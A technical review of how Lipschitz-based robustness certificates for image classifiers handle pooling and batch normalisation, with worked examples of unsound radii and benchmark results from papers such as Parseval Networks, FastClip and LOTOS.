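*Parseval Networks* (Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2017) derives Lipschitz constants for linear layers, convolutions, sums of branches and activation functions, but not for pooling or batch normalisation. Its training method aims for a constant of at most 1 in every hidden layer. The method keeps the rows of each weight matrix close to orthonormal (perpendicular and of length 1) and rescales convolutions to allow for overlapping kernel windows. It also replaces the sum x + f(x) in a residual block with a weighted average, because the sum can have constant 2 even if f has constant 1.

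*Parseval Networks: Improving Robustness to Adversarial Examples* does not report whether its Parseval networks used batch normalisation, so it is unclear whether the analysis ignored those layers. The ordinary networks in the comparison did use it. The discussion of training speed contrasts Parseval networks with "vanilla networks trained with batch normalization and dropout", which suggests that the Parseval networks had no batch normalisation. In that case the analysis had no such layers to leave out, but if they were present, the Lipschitz limit of 1 covered only part of each network.

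Cisse and colleagues attacked their networks instead of certifying them, so their result holds whatever the networks' Lipschitz constants were. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the best Parseval network classified 55.41% of images correctly at one noise level, against 44.62% for the best ordinary network. Neither was trained on adversarial examples. The difference is evidence that the Parseval network was more resistant to that attack.

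The other paper, *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning* (Yoshida and Miyato, 2017), adds half the sum of the squared spectral norms, multiplied by a fixed factor, to the training loss. The goal is better accuracy on new data, and the paper offers no certificate.

Yoshida and Miyato bound how much a ReLU network can stretch a small perturbation. Near a given input, the network acts as a product of weight matrices and diagonal matrices of zeros and ones. Each diagonal matrix has norm at most 1, so the stretch is at most the product of the weight norms. They say the argument generalises easily to other piecewise linear functions, including max-pooling. For overlapping pooling windows, however, the bound needs an extra factor of √n, where n is the maximum number of windows that contain the same input entry.

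Omitting the pooling factor √n from a weight penalty hardly matters, because the kernel, stride and input size fix it before training. Lowering the weight norms therefore lowers the bound by the same proportion with or without it. Omitting the batch-norm scale is more serious because training can change it. Halving a weight matrix lowers the penalty, but once the running statistics have adjusted, the next batch normalisation layer undoes the change (as long as ε is negligible), and the network is as sensitive as before.

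Yoshida and Miyato do not discuss this effect, although they tested DenseNet, among other networks, and its standard design has batch normalisation before every convolution. The criticism by Tsuzuku and colleagues therefore applies to Yoshida and Miyato's paper, but the omission does not cast doubt on their accuracy measurements. With large training batches, the penalty raised DenseNet's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 63.9% to 69.7%.

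Some earlier work had accounted for batch normalisation. *Improving training of deep neural networks via Singular Value Bounding* (2016) combines a weight matrix and the batch normalisation after it into one matrix by multiplying each row by its scale. It proves that if all singular values of the weight matrix are 1, those of the combined matrix lie between the smallest and largest absolute scale. Tsuzuku and colleagues call their bound for normalisation layers novel, which is fair for robustness certificates, although the calculation behind it was not new.

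### Two more papers, checked against their originals

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues later described how researchers handle batch normalisation. They write that some ignore it, citing the inventors of spectral normalisation, and that others remove it, citing a paper on the singular values of convolutions. Neither description is quite right. They also describe a third group, including Gouk and colleagues, that changes the layer's parameters.

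Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm. Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018) developed it in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* to limit the Lipschitz constant of the discriminator, the network trained to tell generated images from real ones. Training becomes unstable if the discriminator's output changes too sharply with its input. The paper's inequality covers a discriminator made only of weight matrices and element-wise activations, so it needs no factor for batch normalisation.

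"Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks" uses batch normalisation in the generator, but its method places no Lipschitz limit on that network. For comparison, the researchers also trained discriminators with batch normalisation instead of spectral normalisation. They left out the learned factor γ in these discriminators so that the layer would not "overtly" violate the Lipschitz condition, which shows that they knew about the problem.

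Fixing γ at 1 does not solve the problem, because the layer still enlarges any channel whose standard deviation is well below 1, so the word "overtly" is apt. The comparison did not certify a bound, however, and the system with the batch-normalised discriminator did badly, with an inception score (a measure of the quality and variety of generated images) of 6.27 on CIFAR-10, against 7.42 with spectral normalisation.

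Miyato and colleagues do leave out a different factor. For each convolution they use the norm of the reshaped kernel, which is only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. They acknowledge in a footnote that stride and padding affect the true value, but say the difference is only a predefined constant. The lower bound is good enough for stabilising training, but a certificate would need to include the missing factor, which can be as large as 3 for every 3 × 3 convolution with stride 1.

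*The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (Sedghi, Gupta and Long, 2018) gives a fast way to compute all singular values of a convolution whose input wraps around at the edges, and uses it to clip large ones during training. Its main experiment, on a 32-layer residual network, kept batch normalisation, although this is the paper cited for removing it. Clipping the norms to 0.5 reduced the test error on CIFAR-10 from 6.2% to 5.3%.

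In a second experiment, Sedghi and colleagues switched batch normalisation off because the effect of clipping is easier to understand without it. They compared 150 combinations of training settings and clipping limits, then ran a similar comparison with batch normalisation on. Clipping helped in both cases. They used it to regularise the weights and claimed no Lipschitz bound for either network.

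Weight norms are a poor guide to a network's sensitivity when it contains batch normalisation. Sedghi and colleagues clipped the norm of every convolution to 0.1, and the error rose only slightly, to 6.7%. Without normalisation, two convolutions with norm 0.1 and a ReLU between them would pass on at most a hundredth of any difference between two inputs, and the residual branches would contribute almost nothing. The batch normalisation layers probably enlarged the signal again. Sedghi and colleagues note that γ complicates the interaction, but they do not measure the scales.

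### Do the reasons hold?

A Lipschitz factor of one is often right for pooling. It is exact for max-pooling without overlap, and it is a valid upper bound for average pooling unless border windows exclude the padding. It is therefore safe to leave a pooling layer out of the calculation, but only after checking its stride and padding.

Batch normalisation is a problem for methods that limit every layer to a Lipschitz constant of 1. Suppose a fully connected layer has orthonormal rows, as in an ideal Parseval network, and the next batch normalisation layer has scales 2, 5 and 1. By the 2016 result on singular values, the combined matrix has these scales as its singular values. Its norm is therefore 5, the full value of the largest scale, although the weight matrix alone has norm 1.

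Researchers who want a strict limit therefore have good reason to remove the layer, which leaves a consistent network with a valid bound. But removal is not always possible. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues ran experiments with and without batch normalisation. They kept it in DLA, a classifier that merges features from many depths, because DLA does not train without it. A bound that requires removing the layer cannot cover such a network as people use it.

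Another explanation is that the statistics change with every batch during training, so the simple formula for the layer's constant, which assumes fixed statistics, does not apply. Tsuzuku and colleagues discuss this problem but use the formula during training anyway, and report that it still keeps the network's Lipschitz constant down. The formula is used here only to guide training, so it doesn't have to give a valid bound at every step.

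If batch normalisation uses running statistics, these stop changing once training ends, so Tsuzuku and colleagues need to calculate the network's bound only once. Changing statistics can explain why a training method leaves the layer out, but they don't justify omitting it from a finished network's certificate.

Some estimators omit max-pooling for a mathematical reason. Semidefinite methods replace the product of layer constants with an optimisation problem, in which inequalities describe what each layer can do. Those built for element-wise activations rely on a fact about single numbers. If the input of a ReLU changes by Δx and its output by Δy, the output moves in the same direction and no further, so

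Δy (Δx − Δy) ≥ 0.

Max-pooling breaks this rule because each output depends on several inputs. If a window has the entries 0 and 1 and the second entry rises by t, the maximum also rises by t while the first entry stays the same. For the first entry, the left side of the inequality is then t(0 − t) = −t², which is negative.

An estimator that describes activations only in this way cannot treat max-pooling as another activation function. Pauli and colleagues wrote a condition for the whole pooling layer instead, so the limitation is in the original formulation, not in semidefinite methods in general. This limitation also doesn't explain why an estimator would omit average pooling or batch normalisation with fixed statistics, since both are linear and can be handled like a weight layer.

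### Recent surveys and estimators

Recent surveys still give most of their attention to weight layers. Luo and colleagues restrict their bare product of spectral norms to networks without pooling or batch normalisation, and a reader has to notice this restriction before using the product. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes Parseval networks as keeping the constants of linear, convolutional and aggregation layers below 1. It repeats the original paper's list without mentioning that a complete bound may need other factors.

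Some estimators include max-pooling. Avant and Morgansen's estimator has no separate result for batch normalisation, but it can cover the layer once it is folded into an adjacent layer. Pintore and Després test their bounds on networks ranging from fully connected ones with random weights to convolutional ones, and include two benchmarks in which a simple formula describes the network's output.

The choice of test network can also hide an omission. The following table shows what some common image classifiers contain in their standard form.

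| Network | Max-pooling | Average pooling | Batch normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | three layers, combined factor 8 | none | none |
| VGG-16 | five layers, combined factor 1 | none | none |
| ResNet-18 for large photographs | one layer, factor 2 | one global layer | throughout |
| Residual networks for CIFAR | none | one global layer | throughout |
| DenseNet for CIFAR | none | between blocks and at the end | throughout |

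A program that gives every pooling and normalisation layer a constant of 1 returns a valid product bound for VGG-16, so a test on that network cannot reveal the mistake. A test on AlexNet reveals the error in max-pooling, but AlexNet contains no batch normalisation. Residual networks for CIFAR contain batch normalisation but do not reveal the max-pooling error, and a test on one of them reveals the missing scales only if some of them exceed 1 after training.

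## What omission does to a certificate

Leaving out layers whose Lipschitz constants multiply to c makes the computed radius c times the radius that the full product bound supports. The certificate is still sound if c is below 1, though smaller than necessary, but if c is above 1, the outer part of the certified ball is unproven.

### The radius-error rule

Let P be the product of the constants that the calculation includes, so that the full product bound is cP. For an input with margin m, the supported radius is m / (√2 · cP) and the claimed radius is m / (√2 · P). Hence

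claimed radius = c · supported radius.

The sharper formula, which uses the difference between two rows of the last weight matrix, has the same error because its denominator also contains the bound on the earlier layers.

The factor c depends on the network and not on the input, so every image's radius is wrong by the same proportion. Researchers often publish curves of certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Anyone who knows c can correct such a curve by dividing every radius on its axis by c. Comparing two networks requires knowing c for each, and omitting it can reverse their ranking. For example, if one network has a claimed radius of 0.8 and c = 5, and another has a claimed radius of 0.4 and c = 1, the supported radii are 0.16 and 0.4.

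The error compounds with depth, so it can be large even when each layer's constant is close to 1. Sixteen batch normalisation layers with a constant of 1.2 each give c ≈ 18.5, and sixteen with a constant of 0.8 each give c ≈ 0.028.

The skip connection in a residual block reduces the relative error, because it adds 1 to both the correct bound and the claimed one. If the branch's weights have product P and its omitted constants multiply to c, the correct bound for the block is 1 + cP and the claimed bound is 1 + P. With P = 1 and c = 4.8, these are 5.8 and 2, so the claimed bound is too small by a factor of 2.9, compared with 4.8 without the skip connection. The ratio of the correct bound to the claimed one always lies between 1 and c.

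### A worked network

An example network has three weight layers, with norms 1.5, 1.2 and 2. Batch normalisation follows the first and second weight layers, with Lipschitz constants 3 and 0.8 respectively. Between the two batch normalisation layers is a max-pooling layer with 3 × 3 windows and stride 2, whose constant is 2. The activations are ReLUs, and the margin at the input being certified is 4.

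| Constants included | Product | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| all layers | 17.28 | 0.164 |
| weights and batch normalisation | 8.64 | 0.327 |
| weights and max-pooling | 7.2 | 0.393 |
| weights only | 3.6 | 0.786 |

The omitted constants multiply to 3 · 0.8 · 2 = 4.8, which is the ratio of the last radius to the first.

Adding global average pooling over 7 × 7 elements before the last weight layer introduces a constant of 1/7, so the full product falls to 17.28 / 7 ≈ 2.47. If the margin stays at 4, the supported radius rises to 1.146. The weights-only calculation still gives a product of 3.6 and a radius of 0.786. This radius is now sound because the omitted constants multiply to 4.8 / 7 ≈ 0.69, which is less than 1.

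This safety is accidental, and either of two ordinary changes removes it. If further training raises the first batch normalisation constant from 3 to 5, c becomes 8/7 and the claimed radius is again larger than the supported one. The same happens if a programmer notices that average pooling shrinks distances and adds only the factor 1/7. The product is then 0.514 and the claimed radius is 5.50, which is 4.8 times what the full product supports, even though every factor included is correct.

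### A certificate that is false

The proof doesn't justify radii as large as those above, but they may still be correct for the network. In a smaller example, the certificate is false because the claimed ball contains a counterexample.

A network applies max-pooling with kernel size 3 and stride 2 to the input (0, 0, 1, 0, 0). Both windows contain the middle element, so the outputs are p₁ = p₂ = 1. The score of class A is (p₁ + p₂)/√2, which is about 1.414 here, and the score of class B is the constant 1/√2 ≈ 0.707. The network predicts A with a margin of about 0.707.

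The weight row for A is (1/√2, 1/√2) and the row for B is zero, so their difference has length 1. With a pooling constant of 1, the sharper formula gives a certified radius of 0.707. But lowering the middle element by 0.5 makes both pooling outputs 0.5 and the score of A 0.707, which ties A with B. Lowering it by 0.6 reduces the score of A to 0.566, and the network predicts B. That perturbation has length 0.6, so it lies inside the certified ball, where no perturbation should change the prediction.

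The true pooling constant is √2, which gives a radius of 0.707 / √2 = 0.5. This certificate is sound and cannot be improved, because the tie is exactly 0.5 away.

With the pooling constant left out, the cruder formula, margin / (√2 · L), still gives the correct answer for this network, 0.707 / √2 = 0.5, but only by coincidence. Its √2 allows for a rise in the rival's score, which is fixed here, so the unused allowance happens to equal the missing factor. The error appears when the rival's score can change. If A has the score (p₁ + p₂)/2 and B has 1 − (p₁ + p₂)/2, the weight matrix has norm 1 and the margin is 1. The cruder formula then also gives 0.707, although the tie is still at 0.5.

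Batch normalisation gives an even simpler example. A network has a single input x, a weight of 1, and batch normalisation with scale 5 and no offset. Its output is the score of class A, and class B has a constant score of 0. At x = 0.1 the margin is 0.5. A calculation that uses only the weights certifies a radius of 0.5, but the prediction changes as soon as x drops below 0, which is only 0.1 away.

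With batch statistics, the gap can grow without limit. In the construction by Soleymani and colleagues, the change to a whole batch that flips its class shrinks exponentially with depth, while the margin does not. The weight matrices are orthogonal and the final classifier has norm one, so a weights-only bound is 1 at any depth and the radius computed from it does not shrink. The batches have Euclidean length between 1 and √k, where k is the number of features, so inputs close to zero do not cause the failure.

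### True but unproved

On a large network, attacks often find no counterexample within a radius computed with a missing factor, because the product bound is loose. Let r be the radius the correct bound supports, and let the nearest input with a different prediction be at distance t · r, where t is at least 1. Omitting a factor c from the bound gives a claimed radius of c · r, which is false exactly when c exceeds t. In the pooling example t was 1, so omitting any constant above 1 made the claimed radius false. In ordinarily trained networks, t is much larger.

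On a small network that Tsuzuku and colleagues trained in the usual way, the attack DeepFool, which looks for a short path to the nearest decision boundary, needed a median perturbation of 0.97. This is about 80 times the median certified radius of 0.012, which gives an estimate of 80 for t. They attribute a factor of 39.9 to the gap between the product bound and the sampled global constant, 1.13 to using a global instead of a local constant, and 1.82 to the remaining gap between the local estimate and the attack. DeepFool doesn't always find the closest adversarial example, so the real t may be lower than 80.

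This network had no pooling or batch normalisation. If the bound for a network with the same slack left out a factor of 4.8, the claimed median radius would be 0.058, still far below the smallest perturbation the attack found. Avant and Morgansen report a wider gap for one image and an eight-layer CIFAR-10 network. The global product bound certifies a radius of 0.00039, while the better of two gradient attacks needed a perturbation of 2.6, roughly 6,700 times as large. With that much slack, the attacks would not reveal a missing factor of 8 like AlexNet's.

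The number may well be true, but the calculation has not proved it, and proof is all that a certificate adds to a failed attack. Whether the claim holds depends on t, which the program never computes. Occasionally a better method can supply the missing proof. For example, folding can show that a large batch-norm scale only compensates for a small row of weights.

Slack also shrinks when a network is trained to have large certified radii. After Tsuzuku and colleagues trained the same network this way, the median ratio between the attack's perturbation and the certified radius was 1.72. If such a network had contained one max-pooling layer with constant 2 and the bound had ignored it, the claimed radius would have been false for at least half of the images. An omission therefore does more harm on networks trained for certification than on those whose certificates are nearly useless anyway.

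### How batch normalisation cancels a limit on the weights

Max-pooling's constant stays fixed during training, but the batch-norm scale responds to the weights before it. Multiply a weight layer by a positive number a and let the statistics be measured again. The standard deviation σ of each output becomes aσ, and the combined gain of weight and normalisation, for a weight that was originally 1, becomes

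aγ / √(a²σ² + ε) = γ / √(σ² + ε/a²).

As long as ε/a² is small compared with σ², the factor a has vanished.

In the worked network, suppose that the first normalisation's largest scale comes from a channel with γ = 1 and σ = 1/3. Halving the first weight layer lowers its norm from 1.5 to 0.75 and σ to 1/6, so the scale rises from 3 to 6 and the product of norm and scale stays at 4.5. All scores, margins and distances to the decision boundary stay the same, and so does the supported radius of 0.164. But the weights-only product falls from 3.6 to 1.8, which doubles the claimed radius to 1.57. Dividing the layer's weights by 10 instead gives a claimed radius of 7.86 for the same function.

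If the variance is measured again after the weights are scaled, only ε keeps batch normalisation from fully cancelling the change. With ε = 0.00001, shrinking the weights a hundredfold makes the measured variance about as small as ε, and the channel's gain drops from 3 to about 2.2. Halving the weights of a finished network without updating the stored variances does halve the layer's gain, but it also changes the network's scores.

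A training method that rewards a small weights-only bound rewards shrinking the weights in front of each normalisation layer, even though this doesn't move any decision boundary. If the bound L in Tsuzuku and colleagues' training contained only the weight norms, the network could reach the larger radius required in this way.

Clipping is less easy to cancel than shrinking. It lowers only the singular values above a limit and leaves the others, which changes the shape of the map as well as its size. Take the weight matrix

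```
2   1
2  -1
```

with two uncorrelated inputs of variance 1 and γ = 1. Its singular values are 2.83 and 1.41. Both rows have length √5, so both batch-norm scales are 1/√5 ≈ 0.45 and the folded norm is 1.26. Clipping the singular values to 1 leaves rows of length 1, and the scales rise to 1. The folded norm is now 1. The weight norm fell by a factor of 2.83, the normalisation constant rose by a factor of 2.24, and the layer as a whole became only about a fifth less sensitive.

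### The house-number experiment

Tsuzuku and colleagues compared four ways of training their 16-layer residual network on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. The first used weight decay (a standard penalty on large weights) and dropout, the second used Parseval regularisation, and the third used Yoshida and Miyato's spectral norm penalty. The fourth was their own Lipschitz-margin training with a desired radius of 0.01. Its bound L includes the batch-norm scales and treats each convolution in a residual block jointly with its normalisation layer. They kept batch normalisation in all four networks because, they say, the papers behind the second and third methods also used it.

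They then attacked the networks with 100 iterations of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer. The table gives the accuracy in percent for perturbations up to the stated Euclidean length.

| Length of perturbation | Weight decay | Parseval | Spectral norm penalty | Lipschitz-margin training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no attack | 98.31 | 98.30 | 98.27 | 96.38 |
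| 0.2 | 72.38 | 71.35 | 73.66 | 86.90 |
| 0.5 | 20.98 | 17.92 | 20.35 | 55.11 |
| 1.0 | 2.02 | 0.94 | 1.39 | 17.69 |

Lipschitz-margin training lowered ordinary accuracy by about two points but more than doubled accuracy under perturbations of length 0.5. It also gave more than half of the test images a certified radius above 0.029. The other three networks fell far short of that, although the paper gives no figures for them.

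Tsuzuku and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. Their method controls the batch normalisation layers, which cancel the limits on the weights in the other networks, and it enlarges the margins. The experiment changes both at once, so it does not isolate the effect of batch normalisation. A fifth network, trained with the same margin requirement but with an L computed from the weights alone, would have separated the two effects.

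The three networks trained by the other methods are better evidence for cancellation. None of these methods requires a margin, and two limit the weight norms directly, yet the networks resist the attack no better than one trained with plain weight decay. Cancellation would produce this result, but so would penalties that were too weak, and we cannot distinguish the two explanations without a version of each network that lacks batch normalisation.

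### Compensation, measured

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Telgarsky and Sundaram measured the compensation directly in *Spectrum Extraction and Clipping for Implicitly Linear Layers* (2024). Every 100 training steps, their method, FastClip, uses automatic differentiation to find a layer's largest singular value and lowers it to a chosen limit. The method needs only a linear map, not an explicit matrix, so it can also compute the norm of a convolution combined with its batch normalisation.

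They first trained a small network for handwritten digits and clipped its convolution to several limits. As in the two-by-two example above, lowering the limit increased the norm of the batch normalisation layer and only slightly reduced the joint norm of the convolution and normalisation. They then clipped every convolution and dense layer of a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 to 1 and found pairs of convolution and normalisation whose joint norm was much larger than 1.

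Each residual block in this ResNet-18 outputs the average of its two paths, so its Lipschitz constant is at most 1 if that of its residual branch is. A calculation from the weights alone would therefore give a constant of about 1 for the whole network, with or without batch normalisation, but the two versions behaved very differently under attack. The table gives accuracies in percent on CIFAR-10. PGD is an attack that takes 50 small steps along the gradient.

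| ResNet-18 | No attack | PGD | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation, no clipping | 94.77 | 22.15 | 13.85 |
| Batch normalisation, clipped to 1 | 95.28 | 24.48 | 24.31 |
| No batch normalisation, clipped to 1 | 92.08 | 41.37 | 56.28 |

With batch normalisation, clipping raised accuracy under PGD attack by about two points. Without batch normalisation, the clipped network was far more robust but lost about three points of ordinary accuracy. Clipping can help more than this even when the layer remains. On handwritten digits, it raised accuracy under PGD from 15.3% to 47.9%, and removing batch normalisation as well raised it to 78.5%.

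The comparison does not include an unclipped network without batch normalisation, so part of the jump in the last row may come from removing the layer itself rather than from clipping becoming effective. Removing the layer also requires a clipping method that leaves the network trainable. When Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues removed batch normalisation while using the method of Gouk and colleagues, which scales down the whole matrix instead of its largest singular values, ordinary accuracy fell from 90% to 20%.

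A further experiment shows how much the network relies on the compensation. Holding every batch normalisation layer to a constant of 1, in addition to clipping the weights, lowered the ResNet-18's ordinary accuracy from 95.28% to 90.59%. Controlling the joint norm of each pair instead kept it at 94.63%. In three layers that the researchers plotted, the normalisation constants rose to as much as ten times the limit while the joint norms moved towards 1. The researchers conclude that limiting the normalisation layers separately does not make the network significantly more robust. Their PGD result supports this, at 25.97% against 24.48%, but under the Carlini–Wagner attack the accuracy rose from 24.31% to 41.50%.

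### LOTOS with and without batch normalisation

The later LOTOS paper repeats the comparison for groups of networks that vote on the answer. LOTOS clips each network and adds a penalty when a layer in one network responds strongly to the input direction that the corresponding layer in another network stretches most. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues made the adversarial examples on separately trained networks, some clipped and some not, and tested them on groups of three ResNet-18s for CIFAR-10. The numbers are percent accuracies on these examples.

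| Group of three | No clipping | Clipped to 1 | LOTOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| With batch normalisation | 30.3 | 35.2 | 36.3 |
| Without batch normalisation | 16.4 | 26.4 | 32.2 |

The paper does not label the second row as lacking batch normalisation, but the row's three values match the averages of results that are labelled that way. The levels of the two rows are not comparable, because the attacker's networks were of the same type as the targets and so also differed between rows. The gains within each row are more informative. Clipping added 4.9 points with batch normalisation and 10.0 without it, and LOTOS added a further 1.1 and 5.8. The researchers explain that clipping is less accurate when normalisation layers are present, which also spoils the directions that LOTOS relies on.

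The second row includes the control missing from the earlier paper, an unclipped network without batch normalisation. A single network of this kind scored 16.1%, and a clipped one 26.2%, so clipping appears to help by itself when there is no batch normalisation to compensate for it. Some of this gain may only reflect poor transfer of adversarial examples between clipped and unclipped networks. For groups of three networks, clipping raised accuracy from 19.3% to 39.0% on examples made with unclipped networks, but only from 13.6% to 13.9% on examples made with networks clipped to 1.

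## Ways to keep these layers inside a certificate

A certificate for a trained network can account for pooling and batch normalisation with either a Lipschitz factor calculated for each layer or an analysis that gives a tighter bound than the product of these factors. Before training, the designer can also limit the factors or choose layers whose Lipschitz constant is one. The following table compares these approaches.

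| Approach | Finished network? | Main cost | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint norm of weights and batch normalisation | yes | repeated passes through each layer | nothing in the network, but the product bound stays loose |
| Limit on the batch-norm scales | no | one extra step per weight update | freedom in the scales, sometimes accuracy |
| Semidefinite program | yes | memory | large networks |
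| Local Lipschitz bound | yes | a new calculation for every image | a single bound for all inputs |
| Direct bounds on the outputs | yes | a new calculation for every image and radius | a single bound for all inputs |
| Replacement layers | no | a new training run | sometimes accuracy |

### Calculating a joint norm

Folding can tighten the bound by merging the batch-norm scales D with the weight matrix W, but for a convolution the resulting matrix DW is usually too large to write down. Tsuzuku and colleagues therefore apply power iteration to the convolution and the batch normalisation together, using only the layers' ordinary code:

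1. Draw a random vector u with the shape of the layer's input and divide it by its length.
2. Pass u through the convolution and the batch normalisation, leaving out all offsets. The result is v = DWu.
3. Let automatic differentiation compute the gradient of ½‖v‖² with respect to u. This gradient is (DW)ᵀDWu, and it becomes the new u.
4. Record the length R of the new u and go back to the first step, keeping u. As the steps repeat, R approaches ‖DW‖².

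The method doesn't require programming a transposed convolution, and the same code works for any other linear pair of layers. During training, one round per weight update is enough, because the weights change little between updates. Tsuzuku and colleagues estimate that this adds about as much computation as one more image in each batch.

The estimate approaches the norm from below, so a certificate needs a correction. Let R_k be the length after round k, let N be the number of entries in the layer's input, and let Δ_k = N(R_k − R_{k−1}). Tsuzuku and colleagues prove that the error in the squared norm is smaller than

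(Δ_k + √(Δ_k(4R_k + Δ_k))) / 2

with a probability above 1 − √(2/π), which is only about 0.2. The 128 starting vectors mentioned earlier make a failure very unlikely in any one layer, but a network certificate needs the correction to hold in every layer, so the chances of failure add up.

Take a weight matrix with 1 and 0.01 on its diagonal, followed by batch normalisation with scales 2 and 100. The folded matrix has 2 and 1 on its diagonal and norm 2. Starting from u = (1, 1), power iteration gives these values:

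| Round | Estimated norm | Corrected norm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.972 | 2.789 |
| 3 | 1.998 | 2.240 |
| 4 | 1.9999 | 2.059 |

The correction converges much more slowly than the estimate and gets worse as the input grows. A layer with 64 channels of 32 × 32 has N = 65,536. If its norm is 1, a correction of 1% in the squared norm requires two successive values of R to differ by no more than about 1.5 · 10⁻⁹. Single-precision numbers near 1 are spaced more widely than that, so rounding could make the difference zero and remove the correction. The calculation should therefore use double precision.

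During training, Tsuzuku and colleagues compute the bound from running statistics, which lag behind the current values. Suppose a channel has γ = 1 and its variance suddenly drops from 1 to 0.25, so its true scale rises from 1 to 2. With PyTorch's default averaging, the stored variance gives a scale of 1.04 after one batch and 1.71 after 20. The finished network uses the stored values, so the lag doesn't affect its certificate.

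### Limiting the batch-norm scales

Gouk and colleagues set one limit λ on the Lipschitz constant of every layer and enforce it after each weight update. If the norm of a weight matrix exceeds λ, they divide the matrix by the ratio of its norm to λ. For batch normalisation, they calculate the largest scale from the learned factors γ and a moving average of the variance, and divide all the γ's in the same way. They don't use the variance of the current batch because it is too noisy.

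For example, if a layer has scales 2, 5 and 1 and λ is 2, the method divides all three by 2.5, giving 0.8, 2 and 0.4. This also shrinks the two scales that already met the limit. Lowering only the scale that is too large would give 2, 2 and 1. Gouk and colleagues choose their projection because it gives the closest permitted matrix in the operator norm, but lowering only the one scale gives a matrix that is just as close, since the largest change in a scale is 3 in both cases.

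They measured accuracy on new images. The table shows the results for VGG19 with limits on the Euclidean constants, in percent.

| VGG19 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither method | 88.39 | 56.14 |
| Lipschitz limit only | 88.98 | 57.51 |
| Batch normalisation only | 90.45 | 64.17 |
| Both | 93.25 | 70.19 |

Limiting the scales improved accuracy here, but the resulting bound is still too large for a useful certificate. For a chain of d layers it is λ^d, which is about a million with λ = 2 and 20 layers, counting the batch normalisation layers. Gouk and colleagues also estimate the Euclidean norms of the weight layers with a few rounds of uncorrected power iteration. A layer's norm may therefore slightly exceed λ, so certifying the finished network requires calculating the norms again. This problem doesn't arise in the 1-norm or the maximum norm, because the norms of the weight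 layers can be calculated exactly from sums of absolute values.

Limiting each layer's Lipschitz constant to one would stop the product bound from growing with depth. Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, tried this with a version of batch normalisation that has no learned γ or β. Its Lipschitz constant is one divided by the smallest stored standard deviation, and they divided the layer's output by this constant. Training then tended to diverge or failed from the start, so they concluded that networks need the scale that normalisation introduces.

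The way they enforced the limit may have contributed. If one channel has a standard deviation of 0.01 and all the others have 1, dividing by the largest scale multiplies the others by 0.01. Over five such layers without skip connections, the signal in those channels would shrink by a factor of 10¹⁰, and the weight layers in these networks cannot make up for it because they have norm one. Failure is not inevitable, since Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with every normalisation constant held to 1, though it lost almost five points of accuracy.

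Srinivas and colleagues have the network learn a cap on each layer's Lipschitz constant. If the constant exceeds the cap, they scale the whole layer down to meet it; otherwise they leave the layer unchanged. They describe this as equivalent to setting a minimum for the stored standard deviations. Both methods produce the same constant, but a minimum changes only the channels with small standard deviations, while scaling changes the whole layer.

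The caps start at one and can grow, so the training loss penalises the sum of their logarithms, which is the logarithm of their product. Every weight layer has norm one and the activation function never increases distances, so for a network without skip connections this sum is the logarithm of the network's product bound.

The results below are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. Accuracies are in percent, and the attack is PGD with perturbations up to the stated Euclidean length.

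| Training | No attack | Length 0.1 | Length 0.2 | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77.42 | 37.55 | 16.11 | 100 |
| Capped layers | 77.16 | 39.72 | 17.66 | 160 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.20 | 61.06 | 38.09 | 270 |
| Capped layers and gradient penalty | 77.29 | 63.36 | 42.70 | 350 |
| Adversarial training | 76.96 | 64.70 | 44.98 | 500 |

The gradient penalty penalises large gradients of the loss at the training images. Capping the layers barely reduced accuracy, but by itself it hardly helped against the attack, and the average gradient on test images rose from 19.7 to 22.0. That rise is less surprising than it looks, because the method aims to reduce curvature, which is how much the gradient changes from one input to the next, and curvature fell by about three quarters. The capped networks also use a smoother activation function with its own penalty, so the experiment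 doesn't isolate the effect of the normalisation cap. It also measures resistance to one attack, not certified radii.

### Tighter bounds after folding

Even with every factor correct, the product bound assumes that each layer's worst case meets the next one's. Fazlyab and colleagues reduce this loss with a method called LipLT. For ReLU, it amounts to splitting the function into a linear half and a remainder:

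ReLU(z) = ½z + ½|z|.

For a network that applies a matrix W, then ReLU, then a matrix G, the linear halves combine into ½GW, and the remainder has constant at most ½‖G‖‖W‖. The bound is therefore

½‖GW‖ + ½‖G‖‖W‖,

which is never larger than the product bound, because ‖GW‖ ≤ ‖G‖‖W‖. If batch normalisation follows W, folding replaces W by DW in both terms.

In the earlier example of two layers that double and halve the channels in opposite order, GW is the identity and LipLT gives ½ + 2 = 2.5. The product bound is 4, and the true constant is 1.

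LipLT can tighten the bound more when there is a skip connection. The function x − ReLU(x) is a residual block whose branch has constant 1, so the usual bound is 1 + 1 = 2. LipLT splits ReLU(x) into x/2 and a remainder with constant ½, then combines the x/2 with the skip connection to get |1 − ½| + ½ = 1. This bound is exact because x − ReLU(x) is the smaller of x and 0.

For a single hidden layer without a skip connection, LipLT can at best halve the product bound. It can improve the bound more in deeper networks by combining the linear parts of several layers. Fazlyab and colleagues describe it as less accurate than semidefinite methods but usable on much larger networks, and fast enough to run during training. LipLT handles activation functions that act on one number at a time, so max-pooling still needs a separate factor.

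### Pooling in a semidefinite program

Pauli and colleagues go further by letting an optimiser choose how to measure distance between each pair of layers. After layer k, they measure a difference d by the quadratic form dᵀX_k d, where X_k is a symmetric matrix that gives some channels more weight than others. Each layer has to satisfy one condition, which is that the measure of the output difference is at most the measure of the input difference. The last matrix is the identity and the first is ρ² times the identity. Chaining the conditions gives

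‖F(x) − F(x′)‖² ≤ … ≤ ρ² ‖x − x′‖²,

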